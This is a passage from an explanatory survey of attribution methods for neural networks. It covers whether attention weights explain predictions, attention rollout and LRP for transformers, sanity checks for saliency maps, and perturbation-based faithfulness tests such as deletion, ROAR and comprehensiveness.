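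Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the replacement weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text and the model's own attention layer might never have produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete second models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. This was harder than choosing weights for each text, but they succeeded. On film reviews, the second model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and the average difference between the two sets of weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

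They also showed that some of the datasets couldn't be used to answer the question. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned attention. If learned attention barely improves a model's score, changing the weights should make little difference.

Their strongest evidence in favour of attention came from giving the weights to a simple classifier that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes records, this classifier scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights clearly picked out informative words, but weights can help another classifier without showing which words the original model relied on. On a second set of hospital records, the alternative weights also helped just as much as the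 original ones (0.932 against 0.931).

The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that attention doesn't give the one faithful account of a prediction, but they maintain that it can still give a plausible one. All three studies used small classifiers, mostly recurrent, with one or two attention layers, so their numbers don't carry over to today's transformers. However, every layer of a transformer also mixes information between words, and this mixing is what weakened the link between weights and words in those studies.

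### Why depth makes the weights harder to read

A transformer produces too many weights for anyone to inspect. BERT-base, the language model that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 122 tokens, the average length in their data, it produces more than two million weights. A single heat map can show only a selection or an average of these. An average over heads counts them all equally, although *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) found that most of the heads' contribution came from a few specialised ones.

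Mixing also makes weights in higher layers harder to relate to the input. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared its attention weights with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" token. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 in the first layer, where each position still mostly represents its own word. It was between −0.11 and 0.10 in the next three layers and 0.29 in the last. Above the third layer, the weights in their examples were almost uniform.

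Some information bypasses attention. Each attention block adds its input to its output through a residual connection, so a word's information can reach later layers at its own position without being reflected in any attention weight. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) cites evidence that the information a position keeps usually outweighs what it takes from other positions.

Large weights also tend to collect on tokens that carry little information, called attention sinks. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found large weights on commas, full stops and the special markers that open a text or separate its parts. The value vectors of these tokens tended to be short where the weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. One explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so when there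 is nothing useful to collect, the weight goes to tokens that have little effect on the head's output. This fits an earlier finding that changing the weights on the separator did not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words.

Models that write text have a further bias towards the beginning, because each position can only draw on itself and earlier positions. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a text of four tokens. The first token receives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, about 2.08 in total, while the last token receives 1/4. A display that adds up the weights would make the first token look about eight times as important as the last, although the head's weights were even at every position. Abnar and Zuidema therefore advise correcting for the number of positions that each token can draw on.

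### Tracing attention back through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to account for mixing and for the residual path. For each layer, rollout averages the heads into one table of weights, W. It then gives half the total weight to the residual path:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the table that sends each position entirely to itself. Multiplying these adjusted tables from the last layer down to the first gives each input token's share in the final position.

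A model with two tokens and two layers shows the difference this can make. In the second layer, token 1 puts 0.9 of its attention on itself and 0.1 on token 2. A heat map of this layer alone makes token 2 look unimportant. In the first layer, however, token 1 put 0.8 of its attention on token 2, while token 2 put 0.6 on token 1 and 0.4 on itself. With the residual path included, the shares are:

| Position | Share from token 1 | Share from token 2 |
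|---|---|---|
| Token 1, second layer | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Token 1, first layer | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Token 2, first layer | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Rollout gives token 2 a score of 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.415, about eight times its weight in the last layer.

In the singular-or-plural model, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the effect of replacing words from 0.29 to 0.71. The improvement was much smaller on DistilBERT, a compact pretrained model that Abnar and Zuidema tested on film reviews. The correlation with slopes there rose from 0.09 to 0.13, on only 100 examples. A good result on a small model with a simple task is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

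Rollout also ignores the value vectors and assumes that the residual path always carries exactly half the information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout calculation passes along, not for the exact changes in the network's internal vectors. Rollout has no target score either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates contributions without regard to which class scored highest. For the photograph of the guitar, rollout would give "electric guitar" and "Labrador" the same map.

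*AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted version of rollout on models that generate text. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention and measures the effect on the output. These scores show how well each method's map matches the passage labeled as relevant, but they don't directly measure faithfulness.

### Including the vectors and the target

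Kobayashi and colleagues proposed replacing each attention weight with the length of the weighted value vector. In the "awful film." example, this changes the scores from 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67 to 1.22, 0.18 and 0.03, so "awful" now has the highest score. In BERT, punctuation and special markers contributed little once the vectors were included. The analysis also showed that BERT gives frequent words shorter vectors, which the weights alone did not reveal.

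Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), both get a score of 3, but their sum is zero. The lengths also describe only one layer and aren't tied to a target score. Abbasi and colleagues describe later methods that cover more of the network. GlobEnc includes normalisation but omits the feed-forward layers. DecompX includes those layers and carries separate vectors for the input tokens through the whole network, so it doesn't need rollout.

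Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from a chosen target score. Attention complicates how it divides the relevance because a head multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, and both depend on the input. Gradient times input counts such a product twice, as it did for x₁ · x₂, so a method for transformers needs special rules for attention. Early versions of LRP for transformers had such rules, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that they did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward layers.

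AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends LRP to transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of it:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂̃z/∂xᵢ

Here z is the target score, and the tilde marks a gradient computed with modified rules at activation functions, attention and normalisation. Computing the scores takes only one backward pass. They can be positive or negative. Unlike rollout scores, they change with the target. Researchers are still discussing the rules. For example, *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers also needs to assign relevance to information about each token's position.

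### How raw attention compares on language models

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared attribution methods on open language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They removed the words each method scored highest from each text and recorded how often the answer changed. A higher number in the table means the method found words that mattered more in this test.

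| Method | IMDb film reviews | SST-2 review sentences | BoolQ yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.305 | 0.296 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |

Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero at a time and measures the effect. Raw attention did nearly as well as Value Zeroing on film reviews, but only slightly better than random scores on questions about a passage, so it is hard to say in general whether attention is a good attribution method. The low scores for integrated gradients may partly come from approximation error, because Huang and Chan used only 16 steps.

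Attention also did well on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. Huang and Chan kept or removed words at random, with probabilities based on each method's scores. Of the eight methods, attention had the best average for keeping words and was a close second for removing them.

However, removing a word also changes the attention weights on the remaining words. When Huang and Chan held all the weights at their original values, several methods consistently did better than attention. In the test of keeping words, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and plain slopes beat attention on both smaller models, by at most 0.015. Huang and Chan concluded that some words with large attention weights have little effect on the output. Their comparison didn't include rollout or AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether those corrections would have helped.

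Abbasi and colleagues tested DecompX, which does include value vectors. When they removed high-scoring words from film reviews, BERT's confidence fell by an average of 0.574 with DecompX and 0.367 with integrated gradients. DecompX was designed for networks like BERT, and they could not apply it to Llama 2. Their own method, NormXLogit, applies the model's output layer to each token's final vector and multiplies the result by the length of the token's input vector. On Llama 2, removing the words that NormXLogit scored highly lowered confidence by 0.341, compared with 0.256 for random scores. The three gradient methods they tested did worse than random there, at 0.216 to 0.236, so gradient scores can also fail on a language model.

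### What a person can learn from an attention display

An attention display shows where a head takes information from, which can help someone study how a network works. Kobayashi and colleagues give an example from a German-to-English translation system that has just written "a" and is about to write "student". Attention focuses on "ein" ("a") in the earlier layers and on "Schüler" ("student") in the later ones.

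Explaining behaviour from the weights is much harder. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the words "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 whether the model obeyed or not. The forbidden word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Since the weight on "Do not" was just as low when the model obeyed, a low weight after a failure doesn't show that the model failed because it neglected the instruction. These figures are averages over heads, so a difference in a few heads could have gone unnoticed.

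A message that receives more attention doesn't necessarily have more effect, either. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message given to a language model. Only one kind affected the model's behaviour, and it received less attention than another kind, which received the most. The attention comparison covered just 36 matched cases and one layer, but it is enough to show that the amount of attention isn't a reliable measure of influence.

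Attention weights can still suggest which words to test. In Huang and Chan's experiments, making a heat map from attention took about 0.3 seconds per film review, compared with 45 seconds for Value Zeroing. A user can remove the few words with the largest weights and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer may depend on words with small weights, or several words may each be enough to produce it.

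## Can a map that makes sense to a person be wrong about the model?

Yes, a heat map can outline the object a person expects to see and look much the same after someone replaces all the network's learned weights with random numbers.

Jacovi and Goldberg, who warned that a judge could mistake a convincing explanation for a true one, find the same confusion in research. They say that several papers, including the one that introduced SHAP, don't clearly separate plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it describes the model), and they call this dangerous. They recommend keeping any human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. A person who could tell by looking whether a map is right about the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the map.

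Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as yes or no, and propose asking how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. A researcher who looks for a counterexample to a method will therefore nearly always find one, and papers presenting such counterexamples had become common by 2020. A method might still be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for another. Jacovi and Goldberg leave it to other researchers to decide how to measure this.

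### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for a minimum requirement that any faithful attribution method should meet. They began with an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles the maps from some attribution methods. The edges it marks can also coincide with the features that seem to matter for the predicted class.

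If a map reflects what a network has learned, then destroying what the network learned should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values in two ways. In the first, they started at the output layer and worked down towards the input. For the Inception image network, they computed new maps at each of the 17 steps. In the second, they randomized a single layer and left the others intact.

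In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network learned the shuffled labels of more than 95% of its training images, which it could only do by memorizing them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real diagnoses or randomly assigned ones, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

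| Method | After randomizing the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit as positive |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random ones. They concluded that the two guided methods can't help anyone find faults in a model.

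Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of Inception. The ranking of the pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

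### Why the outline stays

Both methods multiply something computed from the network by the pixel's own value, or by its distance from the baseline. Suppose a strip of four pixels crosses one stroke of a white digit on a black background. Gradient times input might give these scores:

| Pixel value | Slope, trained network | Score | Slope, random network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
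| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two networks have nothing in common, and each white pixel gets a positive score from one and a negative score from the other. But the black pixels score zero in both, so the stroke in a map of absolute values comes from the image and appears with either network.

Edges can appear even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter, passes the results through ReLU units and adds up their outputs. The slope at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are switched on. In a uniform area, the same units are on around every pixel, so all the slopes are equal. At an edge, different units are on, so the slope changes and the edge shows up in the map, even if the filter has learned nothing. They suggest that something similar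 may happen in deeper networks.

### How much should a map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the model's weights, but object to using randomization tests to rank or reject attribution methods.

Sundararajan and Taly had already replied in earlier work that integrated gradients passes the test if the signs of the scores are kept. This fits the original results, and it means that the outcome depends as much on how the scores are displayed as on the method. Users who see only absolute values can mistake the map of a random network for that of a trained one, and showing the signs gives them a better chance of noticing.

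Yona and Greenfeld found that some methods seem to fail because of the task. Handwritten digits may be such a case. A network that learned true labels and one that learned shuffled labels both have little to use except the strokes, so faithful maps of both could outline the digit.

Binder and colleagues add that the randomized network is often less different from the original than it seems. The test randomizes layers from the top down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should give the lake a score near zero both before and after randomization. When they randomized the upper layers of the image classifier VGG-16, the lake, the grass and other plain areas stayed irrelevant.

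Units with large values also tend to keep their influence when the weights above them are random. Suppose one group's values are at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's will match or exceed it at most about 3% of the time, according to a theorem in the paper. The parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate a map even after randomization.

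Some image networks have residual connections that bypass their layers, as transformers do. In one such network, ResNet-34, randomizing a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. Since the model still behaved much as before, a faithful map should also change little.

The similarity measure creates a separate problem. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. One of the factors that SSIM multiplies together is

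(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get nearly the best possible result, although its maps would contain no information about any model. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and by SSIM they stayed about as similar as those of the two guided methods in the 2018 experiments, even though Adebayo and colleagues say that Grad-CAM passes.

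Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test's results with those of a perturbation test, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found patches that mattered much more to the model than those found by gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Perturbation tests have weaknesses too, so this doesn't establish that guided backpropagation is reliable. But it shows that a method can fail to reflect changes in the weights and still point to parts of the image that the trained model needs. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomization test only to check whether randomization affects the maps at all.

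### The tests in 2026

Researchers still use the randomization tests, and the choice of measure still affects the outcome. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, propose splitting a trained network into two parts with no negative weights and computing relevance scores from those parts. They call their versions of LRP and a Grad-CAM-like method SplitLRP and SplitCAM. To test them, they randomized the last three layers of VGG-16. Lower numbers here mean that the map changed more:

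| Method | Rank correlation, with signs | Similarity of edge directions | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.471 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM, layer 12 | 0.729 | 0.736 | 0.202 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.365 | 0.716 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |

By rank correlation, SplitLRP's map did not change at all and DeepLIFT's changed a great deal, but by SSIM, DeepLIFT's map changed least. Zimmermann and Loho report that SplitLRP is insensitive to these layers, but they overstate SplitCAM's results. They write that its similarities are well below those of every older method, particularly in rank correlation and SSIM. This is true for SSIM, but in rank correlation, the integrated gradients map changed more than the maps from five of the six versions of SplitCAM.

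Another common measure, cosine similarity, can miss a complete reversal. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank three patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99 because all the scores are positive and close together. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar result for a medical image classifier that produces its own relevance map. After randomization, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the two maps shared only 10.9% of their highest-scoring tenth of patches, about the 10% expected by chance.

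*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues as the reason, but the rank correlation it uses still ignores signs.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be of no use for the task at hand, as Sarpong and Commey point out. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the weight test to Aurora, a weather forecasting model, and every method's maps collapsed once all of the network's weights were random. The paper concludes that the maps depend on what Aurora learned, but that this doesn't establish their scientific validity.

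### Comparing the scores with human highlights

Many researchers evaluate relevance scores by comparing them with what people mark. For text, annotators highlight the words that justify a label, and software measures how much the highest-scoring words overlap with the highlights. For images, people outline the object, and software measures how much of the total relevance falls inside the outline or checks whether the highest-scoring pixel does.

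This comparison measures plausibility, and a model that relies on a shortcut shows why it can't also measure faithfulness. Take the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues, which used the header word "Posting" to recognize posts about atheism. An annotator asked to justify the label would highlight words about religion. The agreement with a map then depends on both the model and the method:

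| What the model relies on | Faithful scores | Scores that always favour words about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Words about religion | High agreement | High agreement |
| The word "Posting" | Low agreement | High agreement |

If the model relies on "Posting", faithful scores should fail the comparison with the annotators' highlights, because they mark a word that no annotator would choose. The unfaithful scores pass, so a researcher who picked the method with the best agreement would pick the one that hides the fault. Low agreement doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut either, since wrong scores can also miss the highlighted words.

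The same problem arises whenever a model makes a mistake. Annotators mark the evidence for the correct label, but faithful scores should highlight whatever led the model to the wrong label. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human labels of any kind to test faithfulness. Human highlights become more informative once other tests have shown that the scores are faithful, because disagreement then shows that the model uses evidence people wouldn't accept.

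In Zimmermann and Loho's results, one version of SplitLRP produced maps that looked right but did badly on other tests. It put its highest score inside the object in 87% of the test images, compared with 46% for random scores. But its ranking of the pixels barely changed when the network's last three layers were randomized (rank correlation 0.999). Those layers turn the patterns the rest of the network finds into class scores, so a map that hardly depends on them can't explain much about why the network chose one class over another. Removing the highest-scoring pixels also lowered the class score slightly less than removing random ones.

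They also tested a mask that put all its relevance inside the object. It scored perfectly on both comparisons with the human outline, yet removing the pixels it marked had much less effect than removing random pixels. This may be partly because scattered gaps disturb a network more than one compact gap does, so the result is weak evidence that the network ignored the object.

People can also arrange models and explanations so that the scores look harmless.

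### Studies that measured both

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared eight attribution methods on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To measure plausibility, they compared the scores with words that people had highlighted. To measure faithfulness, they gave the same model an English sentence and its translation into Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French, and checked whether matching words got similar scores. For example, they compared the score of "8pm" with the summed scores of the German "20" and "Uhr". They chose this test over removing words because the damaged sentences may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

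The methods that did best on plausibility were not the ones that did best on faithfulness. The way the software combined the scores also mattered a great deal. Gradient methods produce a score for every number in a word's embedding, and the software has to reduce these to one score per word. It can average them, in which case positive and negative scores cancel, or take the length of the whole list, which discards the signs. This table gives the average rank correlation between English and the other languages:

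| Method | Average | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.059 | 0.720 |
| Layer activation | 0.555 | 0.697 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.188 | 0.610 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.003 | 0.566 |

Methods that return one score per word directly did poorly: 0.228 for Shapley values, 0.148 for occlusion and 0.042 for LIME.

However, agreement across languages is a weak test of faithfulness. It can expose inconsistent methods, but a method that always gave high scores to nouns would do well regardless of how the model used them. Layer activation, which came second, scores each word using the values a layer produces for it. Those values don't depend on the target score, and the method's result was the same to four decimal places for both targets in the study.

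Earlier work had found that image networks that resist noise produce more plausible relevance maps. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) asked whether these networks are easier to explain. To measure faithfulness, they added a faint copy of the relevance map to the image and recorded how far the network's accuracy fell. They concluded that networks that resist noise generally don't have more faithful maps, even though the maps look better. One type of network, whose weights are uncertain quantities, was a consistent exception when they used plain gradients.

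One way to test a map is to alter the input slightly and measure how much accuracy the network loses. This test can underrate a perfectly faithful map, because a network trained to resist noise may lose less accuracy. The test also favours gradients, because a gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change has the most effect.

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, reached the opposite conclusion from Zaman and Belinkov. They computed relevance scores for short film reviews, voice commands and newsgroup posts, using two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Shapley values and LIME did well on both faithfulness and plausibility, so Lu and Ma argue that researchers can improve the two together.

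Lu and Ma's evidence for plausibility is thin. GPT-4 produced the "human" word rankings, which they checked against one researcher's (correlations of 0.71 to 0.86). For reviews and commands, the four highest-scoring words from Shapley values and LIME overlapped with GPT-4's top four by more than 60%. But these texts averaged only seven to nine words, so four words picked at random would overlap by about half. Across all the words, the two methods' rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. The faithfulness test also suits Shapley values and LIME, since it removes words, as both methods do to compute their scores.

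Replacing the words that GPT-4 ranked highest in the newsgroup posts lowered BERT's confidence by 0.58, compared with 0.89 for Shapley values and 0.22 for integrated gradients. GPT-4 had no access to BERT's internal workings and chose the words that a reader would expect to matter. The 0.58 drop suggests that BERT often relied on those same words, in which case faithful scores would look plausible too. Replacing them would have had little effect on a model that relied on message headers.

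*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) compares scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer passages. The scores for pairs of passages were best on most of the four properties measured, but no type was best on all of them.

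## How is faithfulness tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Most researchers test whether relevance scores are faithful with a perturbation test, in which they remove parts of the input in order of their scores and measure how the model's output changes. They test the scores against the model because human highlights can't show whether the scores are faithful.

### Deletion and insertion

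A deletion test for images starts with a photograph, a class and a heat map. The tester ranks the pixels by their heat map scores, replaces the top few percent with a plain colour, runs the network again and records the class score. The tester repeats this with the next few percent until every pixel has been replaced. Plotting the class score against the share of pixels replaced gives the deletion curve. If the pixels ranked highest are the ones the class score depends on, the curve falls early, so a small area under the curve is a good result.

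An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels, highest-scored first. The curve should rise early, so a large area under it is a good result. The test measures how well the network does with little besides the top pixels, rather than without them as in deletion.

Both tests use only the order of the scores. The gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion gave different scores for x₁ · x₂ + x₁, but all three ranked x₁ first, so they would get identical curves. A good curve therefore doesn't show whether one input counted twice as much as another.

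The tests also work on text. In *Grad-ELLM*, another version of their study of language models, Huang and Chan (2026) ran both tests on Llama, removing or restoring 5% of the tokens at a time. Value Zeroing had the best average on deletion. DeepLIFT did best on insertion, where Llama's answer differed from the original least often on average (0.142, against 0.213 for random scores). A researcher who ran only one test would choose a different method depending on which test it was.

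A test can also favour methods that resemble it. Huang and Chan argue that Value Zeroing should in theory be unbeatable on a test that measures changes in probability, because the method scores each token by the effect of blanking it. But the test removes several tokens at once, and scores from single removals don't reliably predict their combined effect.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, researchers often replace the whole curve with two numbers. They take the highest-scored words, called the rationale, and compute

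comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the rationale)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the rationale alone)

where f is the probability of the model's original answer. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those words alone should nearly restore the original output.

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that the review "a dull, lifeless film" is negative. The table shows invented results for three possible rationales:

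| Rationale | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lifeless | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| dull, lifeless | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| a, film | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The two adjectives together score well on both measures, and "a" and "film" score badly on both. "Lifeless" alone is nearly enough to produce the answer, but removing it changes little because "dull" is still there. A tester who looked only at comprehensiveness for one-word rationales would conclude that "lifeless" hardly matters.

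The result depends on the length of the rationale, which someone has to choose. Within the rationale, every word counts equally, so a method that scores "dull" at 0.9 and "lifeless" at 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores both at 0.5.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all of these tests is that an input with parts removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A network trained on whole photographs can't be expected to respond sensibly to a photograph of a dog with grey patches over it. If its confidence falls, that may be because the patches cover evidence of the dog, or only because the network wasn't trained on images with grey patches.

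Comparing the result with random removal gives some idea of how much of the drop comes from removing pixels at all. Suppose removing the top 20% of pixels lowers a class probability from 0.90 to 0.30, and removing a random 20% lowers it to 0.50. The extra 0.20 drop is evidence for the map's ranking, but much of the other 0.40 may be damage that any holes would cause. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because scattered gaps can disturb a network more than the compact ones a heat map usually leaves.

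*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, describes work by Wang and Wang (2024), who optimized for the test itself by searching for the order of removal that changed the prediction most. An order found this way can get an excellent result by exploiting how the model reacts to damaged inputs, but it needn't reflect how the model handled the intact input.

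### Training a new model on the damaged inputs

Sara Hooker and colleagues responded to this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) with a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester computes relevance scores for all the images in the training and test sets, replaces the top-scoring pixels of each image with a constant value, and trains a new network on the altered images. This lets the new network get used to the gaps before the tester measures its accuracy. If it is much less accurate than the original, the missing pixels held information that the task requires. Training involves chance, so Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed.

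ROAR was first tried on artificial data in which the informative inputs were known. The retrained model's accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the informative ones began to go. In this case at least, removing inputs did not in itself lower accuracy.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, which required training 120 networks. This was feasible for the researchers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, but not on the much larger ImageNet.

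According to Cai and colleagues, Hooker's team found that many popular methods did no better than random scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. When the researchers used integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. The researchers suspected that its smooth maps gave it an advantage, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, which raised that method's results to about the same level.

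*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that processing a finished map without consulting the model or the data often improved a method's ROAR result, even though such processing can't add information about the model. On three image datasets, blurrier maps consistently did better, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD, a variant of the test. The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. If a sharp map marks every second pixel of a dog's ear for removal, a retrained network can work out the ear from the remaining pixels, but a blurred map marks the whole ear.

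### A retrained model is a different model

Another limitation of ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a new network, while the scores describe the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR results therefore indicate how well a method finds the important features of the dataset, more than how well it explains a particular model.

The newsgroup classifier that used "Posting" to recognise posts about atheism shows how ROAR can underrate a faithful method. Such a method gives "Posting" a high score, so ROAR deletes the word from every post. A new classifier trained on the remaining text may learn the words about religion and do just as well. Accuracy would then barely fall, and the faithful method would get a poor result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that, if several inputs carry exactly the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

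Cai and colleagues identify another cause of misleading results, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so inputs with large negative scores stay in the image. Those inputs can still help a new network recognise the class. A small example shows how a useful feature can get a negative score. Suppose a network has two classes, dog and wolf, and both have a raw score of 0 when the ears are hidden, so each has a probability of 0.50. Showing the ears adds 1 to the raw score for dog and 2 to the one for wolf. The probability of dog is now

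e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27

The ears are evidence for a dog because they raise its raw score, but they are stronger evidence for a wolf, so they lower the dog's probability. If relevance is computed for the probability, the ears get a negative score for "dog", so ROAR leaves them in the image. A new network trained on these images can then use the ears to recognize the dog.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scored inputs and removing the rest before retraining. If the scoring method is good, the new network should have high accuracy. They tested integrated gradients on photographs with 90% of the input removed. Networks trained on the highest-scored pixels were over 20% more accurate than those trained on the pixels ROAR left. When the researchers instead removed the pixels whose scores had the largest absolute values, accuracy fell 6% below the result for random removal. By this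 measure, integrated gradients had found useful pixels, but ROAR did not reveal this because it left pixels with negative scores in place.

Keeping pixels doesn't remove the original problem, because the tester still trains a new network. Cai and colleagues therefore also suggest updating only the last layer of the original network, which leaves the layers that extract image features unchanged. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, this is 100 times faster than full retraining. It is also closer to a test of the original model, although the unchanged layers again have to process images with most of their pixels missing.

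### Removing words at random, in proportion to their scores

Another approach makes the removal gentler. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, the "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, need relevance scores between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, the software keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the other words' embeddings with zeros. For Soft-NC, it removes each word with that probability. The tester then measures the distance D between the model's output probabilities before and after:

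D = (1/√2) · √Σᵢ(√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the original probability of the i-th possible next token and p′ᵢ is its new probability. If D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the metrics are

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D after keeping) / D₀

Soft-NC = D after removing / D₀

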